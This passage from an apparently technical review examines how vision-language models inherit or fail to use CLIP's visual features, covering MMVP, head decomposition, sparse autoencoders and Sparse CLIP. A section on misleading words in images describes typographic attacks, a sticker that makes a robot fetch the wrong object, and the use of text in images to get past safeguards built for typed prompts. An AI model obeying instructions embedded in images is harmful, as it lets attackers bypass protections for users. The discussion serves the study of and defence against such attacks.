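*Eyes Wide Shut?* (Tong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case that vision-language models inherit faults from CLIP. The team searched two image collections for "CLIP-blind pairs", which are visibly different images with nearly the same CLIP embedding. Each pair had a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP's ViT-L/14 and below 0.6 in DINOv2. The team then wrote simple questions about the visible difference in each pair, such as whether a dog faces left or right. The test, MMVP, has 300 questions on 150 pairs. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images, so random guessing scores 25 percent.

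People answered 95.7 percent of the questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5 and the other open models scored below 25 percent on pairs. GPT-4V and Gemini, the leading closed models of 2023, scored above chance, but GPT-4V scored more than 50 points below people. These scores can't be used to judge current models.

Tong and colleagues then sorted the differences into nine types, including orientation, number, colour, viewpoint and written text. For each type, they gave several CLIP-style models 15 pairs of images and short descriptions to match. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 matched 19.3 percent of the pairs correctly, and the best model matched 39.3 percent. Larger networks and more training data helped with only two types, colour and the state of an object. The types that were hard for CLIP also tended to be hard (correlation above 0.7) for LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, which both use CLIP's encoder.

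That correlation is weaker evidence than it appears. It rests on nine points, and with so few, the conventional threshold for statistical significance is 0.67. A single image pair also changes CLIP's score for a question type by almost 7 percentage points. Some question types, such as viewpoint, may be hard for models regardless of their encoder.

CLIP embeddings can still encode the difference between two images when their similarity is 0.95, as with the captions with swapped colours. A text could have a similarity up to 0.32 higher with one image than with the other. LLaVA receives patch tokens, which may differ more between the two images than the embeddings used to choose the pairs.

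Tong and colleagues added DINOv2 to LLaVA to test whether better features would help. When they blended the two encoders' features, increasing DINOv2's share improved answers on MMVP until the share reached about 75 percent, but it made the model worse at following instructions. Alternating tokens from the two encoders improved MMVP scores without this loss. The added features supplied details LLaVA had not been using, which is consistent with a fault in CLIP's encoder.

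However, *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP* (2024) reports that LLaVA-1.5 matched the performance of alternating CLIP and DINOv2 tokens with no added features. The method calculates the probability of each next word twice, with the image and without it, and favours words that the image makes more probable. At least some of the missing details must therefore have been present in CLIP's patch tokens, and the language model had relied too much on what usually follows the question.

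In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues blocked parts of self-attention in three vision-language models with CLIP encoders. They too found that CLIP's features already contained object information that the language model could use directly. When the features had less context from the rest of the image, the language model could make up for some of what was missing, so a weak encoder does not set a fixed limit on the whole model.

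### Information that the language model does not use

In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared what an encoder's features can support with the answers a vision-language model gives. Their models paired different encoders with the language model Vicuña. Training had left the encoders unchanged, so both tests used the same image features.

In the matching tasks, one image contains a marked point and a second image contains four candidates labelled A to D. To test the features, Fu and colleagues compared those of the patch at the marked point with those of the patch at each candidate, and chose the candidate with the highest cosine similarity. They gave the vision-language model the images and a multiple-choice question. They also asked the question with a blank image, to measure how much the language model's biases determined the answer.

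The table gives accuracy in percent. Random guessing would score 25 percent on the three matching tasks, 50 percent on depth and art style, and 25 to 33 percent on finding the odd object out.

| Task | CLIP features | Answer with CLIP | Answer, blank image | DINOv2 features | Answer with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in two views of a scene | 53.2 | 18.1 | 24.5 | 81.9 | 17.0 |
| Same part of two similar objects | 38.4 | 29.7 | 29.8 | 53.6 | 22.5 |
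| Parts with the same function | 29.5 | 17.1 | 14.9 | 41.1 | 15.5 |
| Which object is closer | 85.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 88.7 | 65.3 |
| Same art style | 76.1 | 53.8 | 43.9 | 67.5 | 53.0 |
| Odd object out | 50.3 | 32.8 | 30.7 | 59.8 | 31.5 |

The encoders' features did better than the vision-language models' answers on every task, and with CLIP the answers were mostly close to those for a blank image. DINOv2 had the best features on five of the six tasks, but the model that used it didn't give the best answers on any of them. A ranking of vision-language models is therefore a poor guide to which encoder retains the most visual detail, which agrees with the earlier comparison of 70 encoders.

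Fu and colleagues tested three places where the information could have been lost. First, they repeated the feature test on the outputs of the adapter and of the language model's layers. The features generally remained useful up to the final layer, where performance on some tasks dropped sharply. They then added up to ten learned vectors to the prompt, in case the question's wording was the problem, but this helped only slightly. Finally, they fine-tuned the encoder, the adapter or the language model on 5,000 examples of each task, always with the same number of trainable parameters. Fine-tuning the language model helped most on most tasks. On the matching tasks, it also made the early layers attend more to the marked points.

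Part of the difference arises because the feature test has an easier task. It is given the positions of the marked points, whereas the vision-language model has to find the points, read their labels and interpret the question. For depth, the feature test also used a small network trained on other images with known distances. But the gains from fine-tuning show that the language model can learn to use much more of the visual information it receives.

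The encoder still limits performance on some tasks. CLIP's features matched the same point across two views only 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 81.9 percent for DINOv2, and they were barely better than guessing at matching parts with the same function. Fu and colleagues found a similar limit in InternVL, whose encoder was trained together with the language model. When a task could not easily be solved using the encoder's features, the full model could not solve it either.

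Several later studies support the finding that information goes unused. *Visual Representations inside the Language Model* (2025) measured how well image vectors in each layer separated objects from their background. Separation improved through the first two-thirds of the language model and then fell steeply. At their best, these vectors compared well with strong image encoders, so the language model had refined the information before losing it.

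*Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) found that models from the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families often encode the evidence for an answer without making full use of it. The paper's method uses attention in the deeper layers to find the relevant parts of the image, then masks the rest. This improved accuracy in all four families without further training. The paper also adds results from models other than the older ones with unchanged CLIP encoders.

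*VLMs Need Words* (2026) offers an explanation for which details go unused. The models it tested were much better at matching things with names than unfamiliar shapes, even when their internal features held enough information for both. Teaching a model made-up names for the shapes removed much of the difference, because the model could then check whether two shapes had the same name instead of comparing their outlines. Training directly on the matching task worked even better, so these models can also compare shapes without that shortcut. Relying on names would suit CLIP's features, since captions also describe images by naming things in them.

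Failing to find information in an encoder's features is harder to interpret than finding it. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the features of 14 encoders, including those in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4. It retrained each classifier 1,000 times on shuffled answers to measure what chance alone would produce. But the classifiers received an average over the image's features, and averaging can hide a detail that occupies only a few patches. The paper therefore does not treat a score near chance as proof that the information is missing.

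Researchers have also begun to locate the parts of the language model that select visual information. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites work on Qwen3-VL-8B in which certain attention heads follow the image region the model is describing. Redirecting these heads to another region changes what the model describes.

### Misleading words in images

If a vision-language model inherits the typographic effect from its encoder, changing the encoder should improve its answers. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this on seven open models in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*. They used multiple-choice questions from RIO-Bench ("read or ignore") about objects in images with misleading words, so a model has to ignore the words to answer correctly.

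Liu and colleagues searched the last fifth of each encoder for attention heads that carry text. They used the Text Attribution Score described earlier, but replaced the trained transcoder's features with random directions in each head's output. Among thousands of random directions, some will by chance line up closely enough with written text to reveal which heads respond to it. This avoids training another network, and the search took less than a minute for CLIP encoders.

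Many encoders in vision-language models have no class token, so the team calculated the scores for the first patch token, in the top-left corner of the image. Vision transformers sometimes store information about the whole image in unimportant patches, and the team assumed this patch would often hold such information. They then set the output of the selected heads to zero for all tokens. The table gives average accuracy in percent across the easy, medium and hard questions.

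| Model | Original encoder | Edited encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 62.95 | 63.92 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 70.11 | 71.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 64.98 | 66.11 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.24 | 58.47 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 53.07 | 53.08 |
| Gemma3-4B | 44.35 | 46.07 |
| Gemma3-12B | 48.24 | 49.78 |

The largest gain was only 1.7 percentage points, and the InternVL models hardly changed, though Liu and colleagues call the gains substantial. The same approach raised the average accuracy of five CLIP encoders by 16.5 points on RTA-100, the collection of images with misleading notes. For the vision-language models, the team compared the edited encoders only with the originals, not with encoders edited at randomly chosen heads, so it is uncertain how much of a one-point gain comes from removing text information in particular.

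In zero-shot classification with CLIP, the written word can affect the result only through the class token, so switching off the heads that carry it there, as Dyslexify does, removes much of its influence. The edit may do so little in a LLaVA-type model because the language model receives the patch tokens that cover the letters. Even if the late heads add nothing to these tokens, the tokens still contain information about the writing from earlier layers. The edit may also have switched off the wrong heads, since the top-left patch is an imperfect substitute for a class token.

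Removing the writing from every patch token would be a poor solution for a general-purpose model, because a user may ask what object is on a table and then what the note beside it says. Whether the model should use the words depends on the question, so the language model can make a mistake even if the encoder represents both the object and the note correctly. The language model can also treat words in an image as instructions, so people have used such images to get around safeguards designed for typed text.

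The robot in Iranmanesh and Liu's household-robot study used CLIP's similarities directly to identify objects. It had to find a requested object in a simulated home, pick it up and take it to another place. A detector called DETIC outlined the objects and labeled each one. CLIP then compared each outlined region with the requested object's name and replaced DETIC's label if the similarity was high enough. A sticker with the requested object's name could therefore make the robot target the wrong object.

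The robot stored the label in a three-dimensional map of the home, so the error remained after the sticker was out of view. In some trials, the robot picked up and delivered the wrong object. No language model interpreted the image, so this tested CLIP as a classifier, not what a vision-language model inherits from it.

Iranmanesh and Liu added CLIP to the robot's software for the experiment. They say the original version, in which DETIC both outlined and labelled the objects, would not respond to such stickers. The 67.8 percent success rate given earlier is based on only 59 of the 1,199 available trials. The unmodified robot usually failed the task, and they kept only trials in which they could attribute a failure to the sticker. Sampling error alone gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 56 to 80 percent, and the rate could be quite different in the trials they left out.

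## Interpreting the vectors with words and sparse features

To trace an error to the image encoder, researchers need to know what its vectors contain. The individual coordinates of an embedding are a poor guide, because rotating all the embeddings together would change every coordinate without changing any similarity. Researchers therefore rewrite the vector as a sum of interpretable parts, such as word vectors, contributions from attention heads, or features learned by a sparse autoencoder.

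### Contributions of attention heads

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (2024), Gandelsman and colleagues started from the fact that the class token's final state is a sum. The output of an attention layer is itself a sum over heads and tokens. Leaving out the normalisation steps, the image embedding before rescaling is

$$Pz_L=Pz_0+\sum_{l}Pm_l+\sum_{l,h}c_{l,h},\qquad c_{l,h}=\sum_i \alpha_i^{l,h}\,P\,W^{l,h}z_i^{l-1}.$$

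The vector $c_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head *h* in layer *l*. It sums what the head takes from each token *i*, whose state on entering the layer is $z_i^{l-1}$. The attention weight $\alpha_i^{l,h}$, the head's matrix $W^{l,h}$ and the projection *P* are defined as in the analysis of neurons. Because *P* maps each contribution into the shared space, researchers can compare these contributions with text embeddings.

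The method describes a head using a collection of images and a pool of candidate sentences. It records the head's contribution for every image and subtracts the average. For each sentence, it calculates how much the contributions vary along the direction of the sentence's text embedding. It picks the sentence with the most variation, removes that direction from the contributions and from the other sentences' embeddings, and repeats the search until it has a short list of sentences for the head.

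Suppose a head's contributions to the embeddings of four images, after subtracting the average, are (0.10, 0.02) for a red car, (0.10, −0.02) for a red door, (−0.10, 0.02) for a blue car and (−0.10, −0.02) for a blue door. If "red" points along the first coordinate and "a car" along the second, "red" accounts for 96 percent of the variation and comes first in the list. Here "red" describes the whole axis, including the blue end, because the blue objects are as far from the average along it as the red ones.

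Many heads had a recognisable speciality, such as shape or location. Gandelsman and colleagues also used the descriptions to change the model's behaviour. They replaced the contributions of location-related heads with their averages, which made CLIP rely less on the background when it classified birds.

The sum includes only what each head adds directly to the class token, but a head can also affect the embedding through later layers, as neurons do in their second-order effects. The descriptions also depend on the pool of sentences. The search returns a list even when no sentence in the pool describes how a head's outputs vary, so the share of variation that the list explains is as important as the sentences themselves.

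### An image as a weighted list of words

A second method, SpLiCE, treats the finished embedding as a weighted sum of word vectors and ignores how the network produced it. Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings*. The vocabulary comes from frequent words in the captions of LAION-400M. The method subtracts the mean image embedding from the image and the mean text embedding from each word, then rescales the results to length one. Writing $\tilde x$ for the centred image and $\tilde y_v$ for the centred word *v*, it finds the weights that minimise

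$$\Big\|\tilde x-\sum_v w_v\tilde y_v\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_v w_v,\qquad w_v\ge 0.$$

The penalty λ makes most weights exactly zero, so the output is a short list of words, each with a strength. No weight can be negative, so the method cannot describe a photograph of a dog as a large amount of "animal" minus some "cat".

An example in two dimensions shows why the method has to centre the vectors. Let the first coordinate separate images from texts and the second separate dogs from soup, with an exaggerated gap:

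| Item | Original vector | Centred and rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a dog | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| Photograph of soup | (0.8, −0.6) | (0, −1) |
| "dog" | (−0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1) |
| "soup" | (−0.8, −0.6) | (0, −1) |

Zero-shot classification works with the original vectors because the dog photograph is more similar to "dog" (−0.28) than to "soup" (−1). But adding any positive amount of either word moves the sum further from the photograph, so the best weights are both zero and the list is empty. With the centred vectors and λ = 0.2, the best weight is 0.9 for "dog" and zero for "soup". CLIP's actual gap is smaller, so the list would not be empty without centring, but the method would give some weight to words that happen to lie towards the images.

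Centring removes only the gap vector. About half of the squared distance between an image and its caption varies from pair to pair, according to the rough estimate made earlier from CLIP's average similarities. That part remains after centring, and SpLiCE has to approximate image vectors with sums of word vectors despite it. The vocabulary also has no entry for a visual property without a common name, so SpLiCE would have to approximate it with words for other things.

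### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder learns its own directions from a collection of embeddings, so nobody has to supply words. It usually has many more features than the embedding has coordinates. Its encoder turns an embedding *x* into a list of activations *z*, called a code, and its decoder turns the code back into an approximation of *x*:

$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b_0)+b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_0.$$

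The biases $b_0$ and $b$ are learned. TopK keeps the $K$ largest activations and sets the others to zero. Training minimises the average of $\|x-\hat x\|^2$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature in the shared space.

In an invented example, an embedding has three coordinates, (0.80, 0.58, 0.15), and an autoencoder has four features, *K* = 2 and biases of zero. Its encoder calculates each activation as the dot product of the embedding and the feature's direction.

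| Feature | Direction | Dot product | Activation after TopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beach | (0, 1, 0) | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Drawing | (0, 0, 1) | 0.15 | 0 |
| Soup | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −0.36 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 0.80 times the dog direction plus 0.58 times the beach direction, or (0.80, 0.58, 0). The squared error is 0.15², or 0.0225, about 2 percent of the embedding's squared length.

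An older design adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the activations to the loss instead of using a TopK step. In the example with λ = 0.1, the activations that minimize the loss would be 0.75 for dog, 0.53 for beach and 0.10 for drawing. The penalty lowers every activation, including those that were right. TopK avoids this but allows the same number of features for an image of a plain white cup as for one of a crowded street.

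In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025) trained one autoencoder with several values of *K* at once, adding up the reconstruction errors. They tested it on ImageNet images, using embeddings from CLIP's ViT-L/14 and 6,144 features. One version left only 0.7 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 17.2 percent for an ordinary autoencoder with *K* = 64. But about 17 percent of its features, or more than 1,000, were active for an average image, and a list that long is hard for a person to read.

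### Separate features for images and texts

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) found in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces* that when an autoencoder is trained on both image and text embeddings, most of its features respond almost only to images or almost only to texts. Photographs of dogs and the caption "a dog" may therefore activate different features. In the extreme case, no image shares an active feature with any text, so the cosine similarity between any image's feature activations and any text's is zero, even though the embeddings themselves match well.

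The matching information does not have to disappear for this to happen. If an image has activations $z_a$, a text has activations $w_b$, and $d_a$ and $d_b$ are the directions of features *a* and *b*, the dot product of the two reconstructions, leaving out the biases, is

$$\hat x\cdot\hat y=\sum_a\sum_b z_a\,w_b\,(d_a\cdot d_b).$$

Comparing the codes directly keeps only the terms in which *a* and *b* are the same feature. An image-only dog feature and a text-only dog feature can still contribute to the similarity of the reconstructions if their directions are close.

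Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026), in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*, blame the training objective. The reconstruction loss treats each embedding on its own, so it gives no reward for describing a photograph and its caption with the same features. They add a term for each matching pair, where $z_i$ and $w_i$ are the activations of feature *i* for the image and the text:

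$$\lambda\sum_i\sqrt{z_i^2+w_i^2}.$$

If both members of a pair activate the same dog feature at 0.8, the sum is 1.13, compared with 1.6 if each activates a different dog feature at 0.8. The term therefore favours shared features. During training, the method also hides the same random set of features from both members before the TopK step, so that TopK selects from the same remaining features for each.

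Kaushik and colleagues trained autoencoders with 8,192 features and *K* = 32 on image and caption embeddings from CLIP's ViT-B/16. They then classified images by comparing the sparse codes instead of the embeddings. The table gives zero-shot accuracy in percent.

| Vectors compared | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original embeddings | 91.6 | 68.7 | 68.6 |
| Codes, ordinary autoencoder | 65.7 | 41.8 | 30.3 |
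| Codes, with the extra term | 80.8 | 52.6 | 35.4 |
| Codes, with the extra term and hiding | 84.2 | 55.4 | 37.3 |

More features became active for both modalities, and fewer stayed inactive for all 10,000 test pairs. Just one image and one caption are enough for a feature to count as active for both, so Kaushik and colleagues also used a different CLIP encoder to measure whether the images and texts that activate a feature have similar meanings. Their method did better on this measure too. They also replaced the autoencoder's usual single bias with a separate one for each modality. Some of the gain may come from this change, because separate biases can absorb the gap vector.

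They support their diagnosis with a theorem. For any completely split set of *p* features that reproduces *n* matching pairs exactly, there is another set in which every pair shares an active feature. The new set has *p* + *n* features, and each code may need one more active feature than before. With the roughly 3 million pairs in their training collection, that means about 3 million extra features, far more than the 8,192 in their autoencoders. The theorem shows that an autoencoder of unlimited size doesn't have to split its features, but it provides little information about one of practical size.

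### Shared features and the modality gap

Dhimoïla and colleagues also want matching pairs to share features. They assume that if a concept belongs equally to images and texts, its feature should have the same average squared activation in both, which they call the Iso-Energy Assumption. To encourage this, they add a small reward for similarity between the codes of matching pairs. Their autoencoder picks one feature at a time and subtracts its contribution before picking the next.

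Tests on artificial data scored how well the true pattern of activations was recovered, with 1 being perfect. When shared concepts had the same direction in both modalities, the reward raised the score from 0.29 to 0.52. When the directions differed, the score was about 0.82 with or without the reward. The reward therefore did not seem to create false shared features when the data had none with a common direction.

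On embeddings from six real models, most of the resulting features responded to both modalities at moderate strength. A few very strong features responded only to images or only to texts and acted like a nearly constant offset. When Dhimoïla and colleagues rebuilt the embeddings without the single-modality features, the image and text distributions nearly merged, and retrieval still worked. They conclude that the alignment between images and texts comes entirely from the shared features and that the single-modality features account for the gap between the two distributions.

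This account explains how alignment can survive the removal. Write an image embedding as $\omega_x+\gamma_x$ and a text embedding as $\omega_y+\gamma_y$, where the ω parts belong to one modality and the γ parts to both. If the ω parts are perpendicular to each other and to the γ parts,

$$(\omega_x+\gamma_x)\cdot(\omega_y+\gamma_y)=\gamma_x\cdot\gamma_y,$$

so removing them leaves every dot product unchanged. Rescaling the shortened vectors to length one could still change which text ranks first.

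The word "entire" overstates the results. One measure divides the alignment explained by shared features by the alignment explained by single-modality features. For CLIP's ViT-B/32, this ratio rose from 0.33 with an ordinary autoencoder to 4.23 with the reward, but for SigLIP 2 it rose only from 0.71 to 1.48. Even with the reward, single-modality features in SigLIP 2 explained about two thirds as much alignment as shared ones. Removing single-modality features affected retrieval more in ViT-B/32 than in the other five models. The score for the change in recall was 0.125 in ViT-B/32 and at most 0.021 in the others.

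Papadimitriou and colleagues concluded instead that single-modality features can support alignment. They looked for pairs of features, one for images and one for texts, that are active for matching inputs and point in similar directions. Such pairs can contribute to alignment, as the double sum above shows. Dhimoïla and colleagues present their result as a contradiction of this, but the difference may come mostly from the autoencoders. In their own ordinary autoencoder for ViT-B/32, single-modality features explained about three times as much alignment as shared ones (the ratio of 0.33). When training rewarded shared features, those features explained more of the alignment in the same embeddings, so neither result is a property of CLIP alone.

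### Different directions for one concept

Both repairs give an image and a text the same direction for a shared concept. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether these directions are the same. They trained one autoencoder on image embeddings and another on text embeddings from COCO, then matched image features with text features that tended to be active for the same image-text pairs. In one match, for baseball, the correlation between the two features' activations was 0.67, but the cosine similarity of their directions was only 0.58, an angle of about 55 degrees. Directions also differed in MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2, even for matches with a correlation above 0.8.

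The baseball features show how this could cause a split. Suppose that baseball is the only concept, that its activation is always 1, and that its image and text directions have a cosine similarity of ρ = 0.58. With two features, an autoencoder can reproduce the image and the text exactly. With one, the best direction lies halfway between them, and the squared error for each is

$$\frac{1-\rho}{2}=0.21.$$

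The reconstruction loss is therefore lower with two features whenever there are enough to spare. Adding the extra term of Kaushik and colleagues favours one shared feature only if the term's weight, λ, is large enough. In this simple case, the sum of square roots is 2 with two separate features and √1.58, or 1.26, with one shared feature. Sharing reduces the extra term by 0.74λ but raises the reconstruction loss by 0.42 over the pair, so it lowers the total loss once λ exceeds 0.57. When λ exceeds 1.26, the total loss is lowest with both activations switched off.

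Lee and colleagues therefore keep the two autoencoders separate and match their features afterwards. They calculate the correlation between every image feature and every text feature over the training pairs, then find the one-to-one matching with the highest total correlation. They renumber the text features to match the image features, leaving all the features' directions the same. The table compares this method with the others on CLIP's ViT-B/32, using the same total number of parameters for each. Retrieval is the percentage of COCO images for which the right caption ranks first, and ImageNet is zero-shot accuracy in percent. Both are calculated from the codes.

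| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | Retrieval | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| One for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1 | 15.7 |
| The same, with the Iso-Energy reward | 0.091 | 4.7 | 13.0 |
| The same, with the group-sparse term | 0.105 | 7.1 | 26.6 |
| One for each modality | 0.089 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| One for each modality, matched afterwards | 0.089 | 16.0 | 25.1 |

Before matching, the two sets of features are numbered arbitrarily, and accuracy is at chance. Renumbering alone raises accuracy to 25.1 percent, which is strong evidence that many image features have a counterpart among the text features. The group-sparse term still does slightly better on ImageNet but has a larger reconstruction error. The Iso-Energy reward barely changed the reconstruction and did not help with either task here. This does not directly conflict with the result from Dhimoïla and colleagues, who used a different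 kind of autoencoder and did not judge their method by comparing codes this way.

The measured angles may overstate the difference in CLIP itself. Dhimoïla and colleagues note that autoencoders trained on the same data often learn quite different features when they start from different random weights. Some of the 55 degrees could come from this instability. Training two autoencoders on image embeddings and measuring the angle between their baseball features would give a baseline.

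The disagreement also depends on how one defines a concept. Lee and colleagues assume that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. If each concept also had one direction for both modalities, an image and its caption would have identical embeddings, so under this assumption any gap must come from differing directions. But an image usually contains much that its caption leaves out, and Dhimoïla and colleagues allow for features found only in images or only in texts. Such features can produce a gap even if "baseball" has a single direction. Both descriptions can fit the same embeddings, because the text direction for baseball equals the image direction plus a difference vector, which an autoencoder may store separately or include in the baseball feature.

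Current evidence suggests that the training objective and the geometry both contribute to the split. An objective that rewards sharing produces more shared features, as shown by the zero-shot scores, but features are harder to share when directions differ.

### Sparsity during CLIP's own training

In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) train a CLIP-style model whose own embeddings are sparse, which removes the need for an autoencoder. They make the final projection much wider and add a ReLU after it, which sets negative coordinates to zero. Their main model, a ViT-L/14 trained on 2.2 billion image-text pairs, has embeddings with 55,296 coordinates, 72 times the usual number.

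Restricting coordinates to non-negative values encourages sparsity, even though the loss has no sparsity term. Two vectors without negative coordinates cannot have a negative dot product, and theirs is zero only if no coordinate is active in both. The easiest way to give mismatched pairs a low similarity is therefore to activate few coordinates for each input. A matched pair can have a high similarity only if its image and text activate the same coordinates, and a coordinate that is active only for images adds nothing to any image-text similarity. The contrastive loss therefore encourages features shared by images and text, while the reconstruction loss does not.

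In small-scale tests, the ReLU alone lowered accuracy, and widening the embedding improved accuracy only when the ReLU was also used. TopK and a penalty on activations, which work well in autoencoders, made the embeddings sparse too early in training and gave worse results. The table compares two large models with an ordinary one trained as a baseline. Retrieval is the percentage of COCO images for which the right caption ranks first.

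| Model | Active coordinates | Average of six classification tests | ImageNet | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | All | 75.1 | 78.0 | 62.7 |
| Sparse | 0.66 percent, about 365 | 75.6 | 77.1 | 59.9 |
| Sparser | 0.47 percent, about 260 | 75.1 | 77.0 | 57.0 |

Classification hardly gets worse, but retrieval does. Qin and colleagues suspect that the sparse models concentrate on the main subject of an image, while COCO captions often mention several things. The wider projection also adds 14 percent to the image encoder's parameters, which may account for some of the accuracy.

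Most features of the sparser model respond to both images and words. The dog feature responds to photographs of dogs, to logos and to written words, much like a multimodal neuron. Because Qin and colleagues trained the model themselves, they could follow features during training. Most features already responded to both images and words after 1 percent of training, but their subjects could still change completely. For example, one feature responded first to goatees, then to Ryan Gosling and later to David Beckham.

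These findings do not apply directly to existing CLIP models, which were designed differently, but they show that contrastive training does not inevitably produce a split between image and text features.

### Testing whether a feature matters to the model

A feature may help an autoencoder reconstruct a vector without affecting the model's output, so researchers test features by changing them. The clearest tests change the original model. CLIP's classifications changed when Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the contributions of location heads, and when Dyslexify switched off heads that respond to text in images. Sparse CLIP's coordinates can be tested just as directly because they are the embedding itself rather than a reconstruction of it.

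Qin and colleagues connected the sparser model to the language model Llama 3.1 8B and asked the combined system to name the main subject of each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They set the features most associated with the correct class to zero and raised those for a random other class before passing the features to the language model. This shifted the answers away from the correct class and towards the other one. Changing one or two features at moderate strength worked well, but stronger changes to many features produced abnormally long, broken answers.

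Removing an autoencoder's features gives weaker evidence, because the test uses reconstructed embeddings instead of the originals. In the work of Dhimoïla and colleagues, the reconstructions had already lost about 12 to 26 percent of the variance, depending on the model. Their most practical test uses words to edit an image embedding. For example, they add a text embedding for the change from red to blue to the embedding of a ruby photograph, to search for photographs of sapphires. The ordinary sum lies far from all real image embeddings, but adding only the text's shared features brings the result closer to them. This lowered a score for how out of place the result was from 0.97 to 0.77 for ViT-B/32 and from 0.99 to 0.61 for SigLIP 2. Clothing searches with these edits worked about as well as with the ordinary sum.

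Increasing a feature's activation shows that its direction can change an outcome, but not that the model normally relies on it. Zaigrajew and colleagues raised the activation of a "germany" feature for a photograph of an Irish police car from 0.3 to 20 and then 30, and a German police car appeared among the nearest images. But they found only 21 activations above 15, across all features, in the entire ImageNet validation set. An increase that large might have the same effect along almost any direction that separates German scenes from others.

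A removal test also needs a comparison with random removals. In *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025) sorted the 1,024 coordinates of a CLIP-style model by whether images or texts activate them more strongly. Setting the 426 most image-dominated coordinates to zero lowered accuracy on an image classification task from 77.6 to 75.0 percent. Setting 426 random coordinates to zero lowered it to 75.7 percent, so the choice of coordinates accounts for only 0.7 points of the 2.6-point drop.

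### What a label for a feature leaves open

Researchers usually name an autoencoder's feature by comparing its direction with the text embeddings of many words and choosing the closest one. Some word is always the closest, even if none fits. Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore accepted a name only if its similarity to the feature was above 0.42 and at least twice that of the second-best word. Of the 6,144 features in one autoencoder, 140 passed. The rest may be meaningless, or may represent things that the vocabulary has no simple word for. The test also rejects features that match near-synonyms, such as "blue" and "bleu", equally well.

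The similarity between a word and a feature does not by itself measure how well the word names the feature, because the score depends on whether the autoencoder's bias is subtracted from the word embedding. When Zaigrajew and colleagues subtracted the bias, as the standard procedure requires, even the best matches reached only about 0.2. When they left it in, correct matches exceeded 0.42. More than 95 percent of the words kept the same best feature, so the change affected the level of the scores much more than their order. A threshold of 0.42 is therefore meaningful only when the bias is left in.

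Names are least reliable for features that respond only to images, because naming them requires a comparison across the gap between image and text vectors. Kaushik and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect blonde hair in photographs of celebrities and listed the features that contributed most to it. With an ordinary autoencoder, the names included "cactus", "polar bear" and "heron". With their own method, they included "blond girl" and "blonde woman", which point to a known flaw in the data, where blonde hair is correlated with being female. "Golden retriever" appeared in both lists. The classifier was the same in both cases and only the features and their names changed, so the first list does not show that the classifier responds to cacti.

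Qin and colleagues name features more directly, by passing 98,619 words through the text encoder and seeing which ones activate a feature most. This is better evidence than finding a word with a nearby direction, because the word and the pictures activate the same coordinate. Even so, a feature they call "British" responds to pictures of currency, buildings and food, while the words that activate it are mostly names of cities. Vision-language models can also write the descriptions, but Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, found that these models often describe features poorly when they have to summarise the examples in one step.

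As with neurons, the examples that activate a feature most strongly are not enough to name it. A "dog" feature might respond only to certain breeds, while other features respond to the rest. Checking this requires collecting dog photographs without regard to the feature and counting how many activate it.
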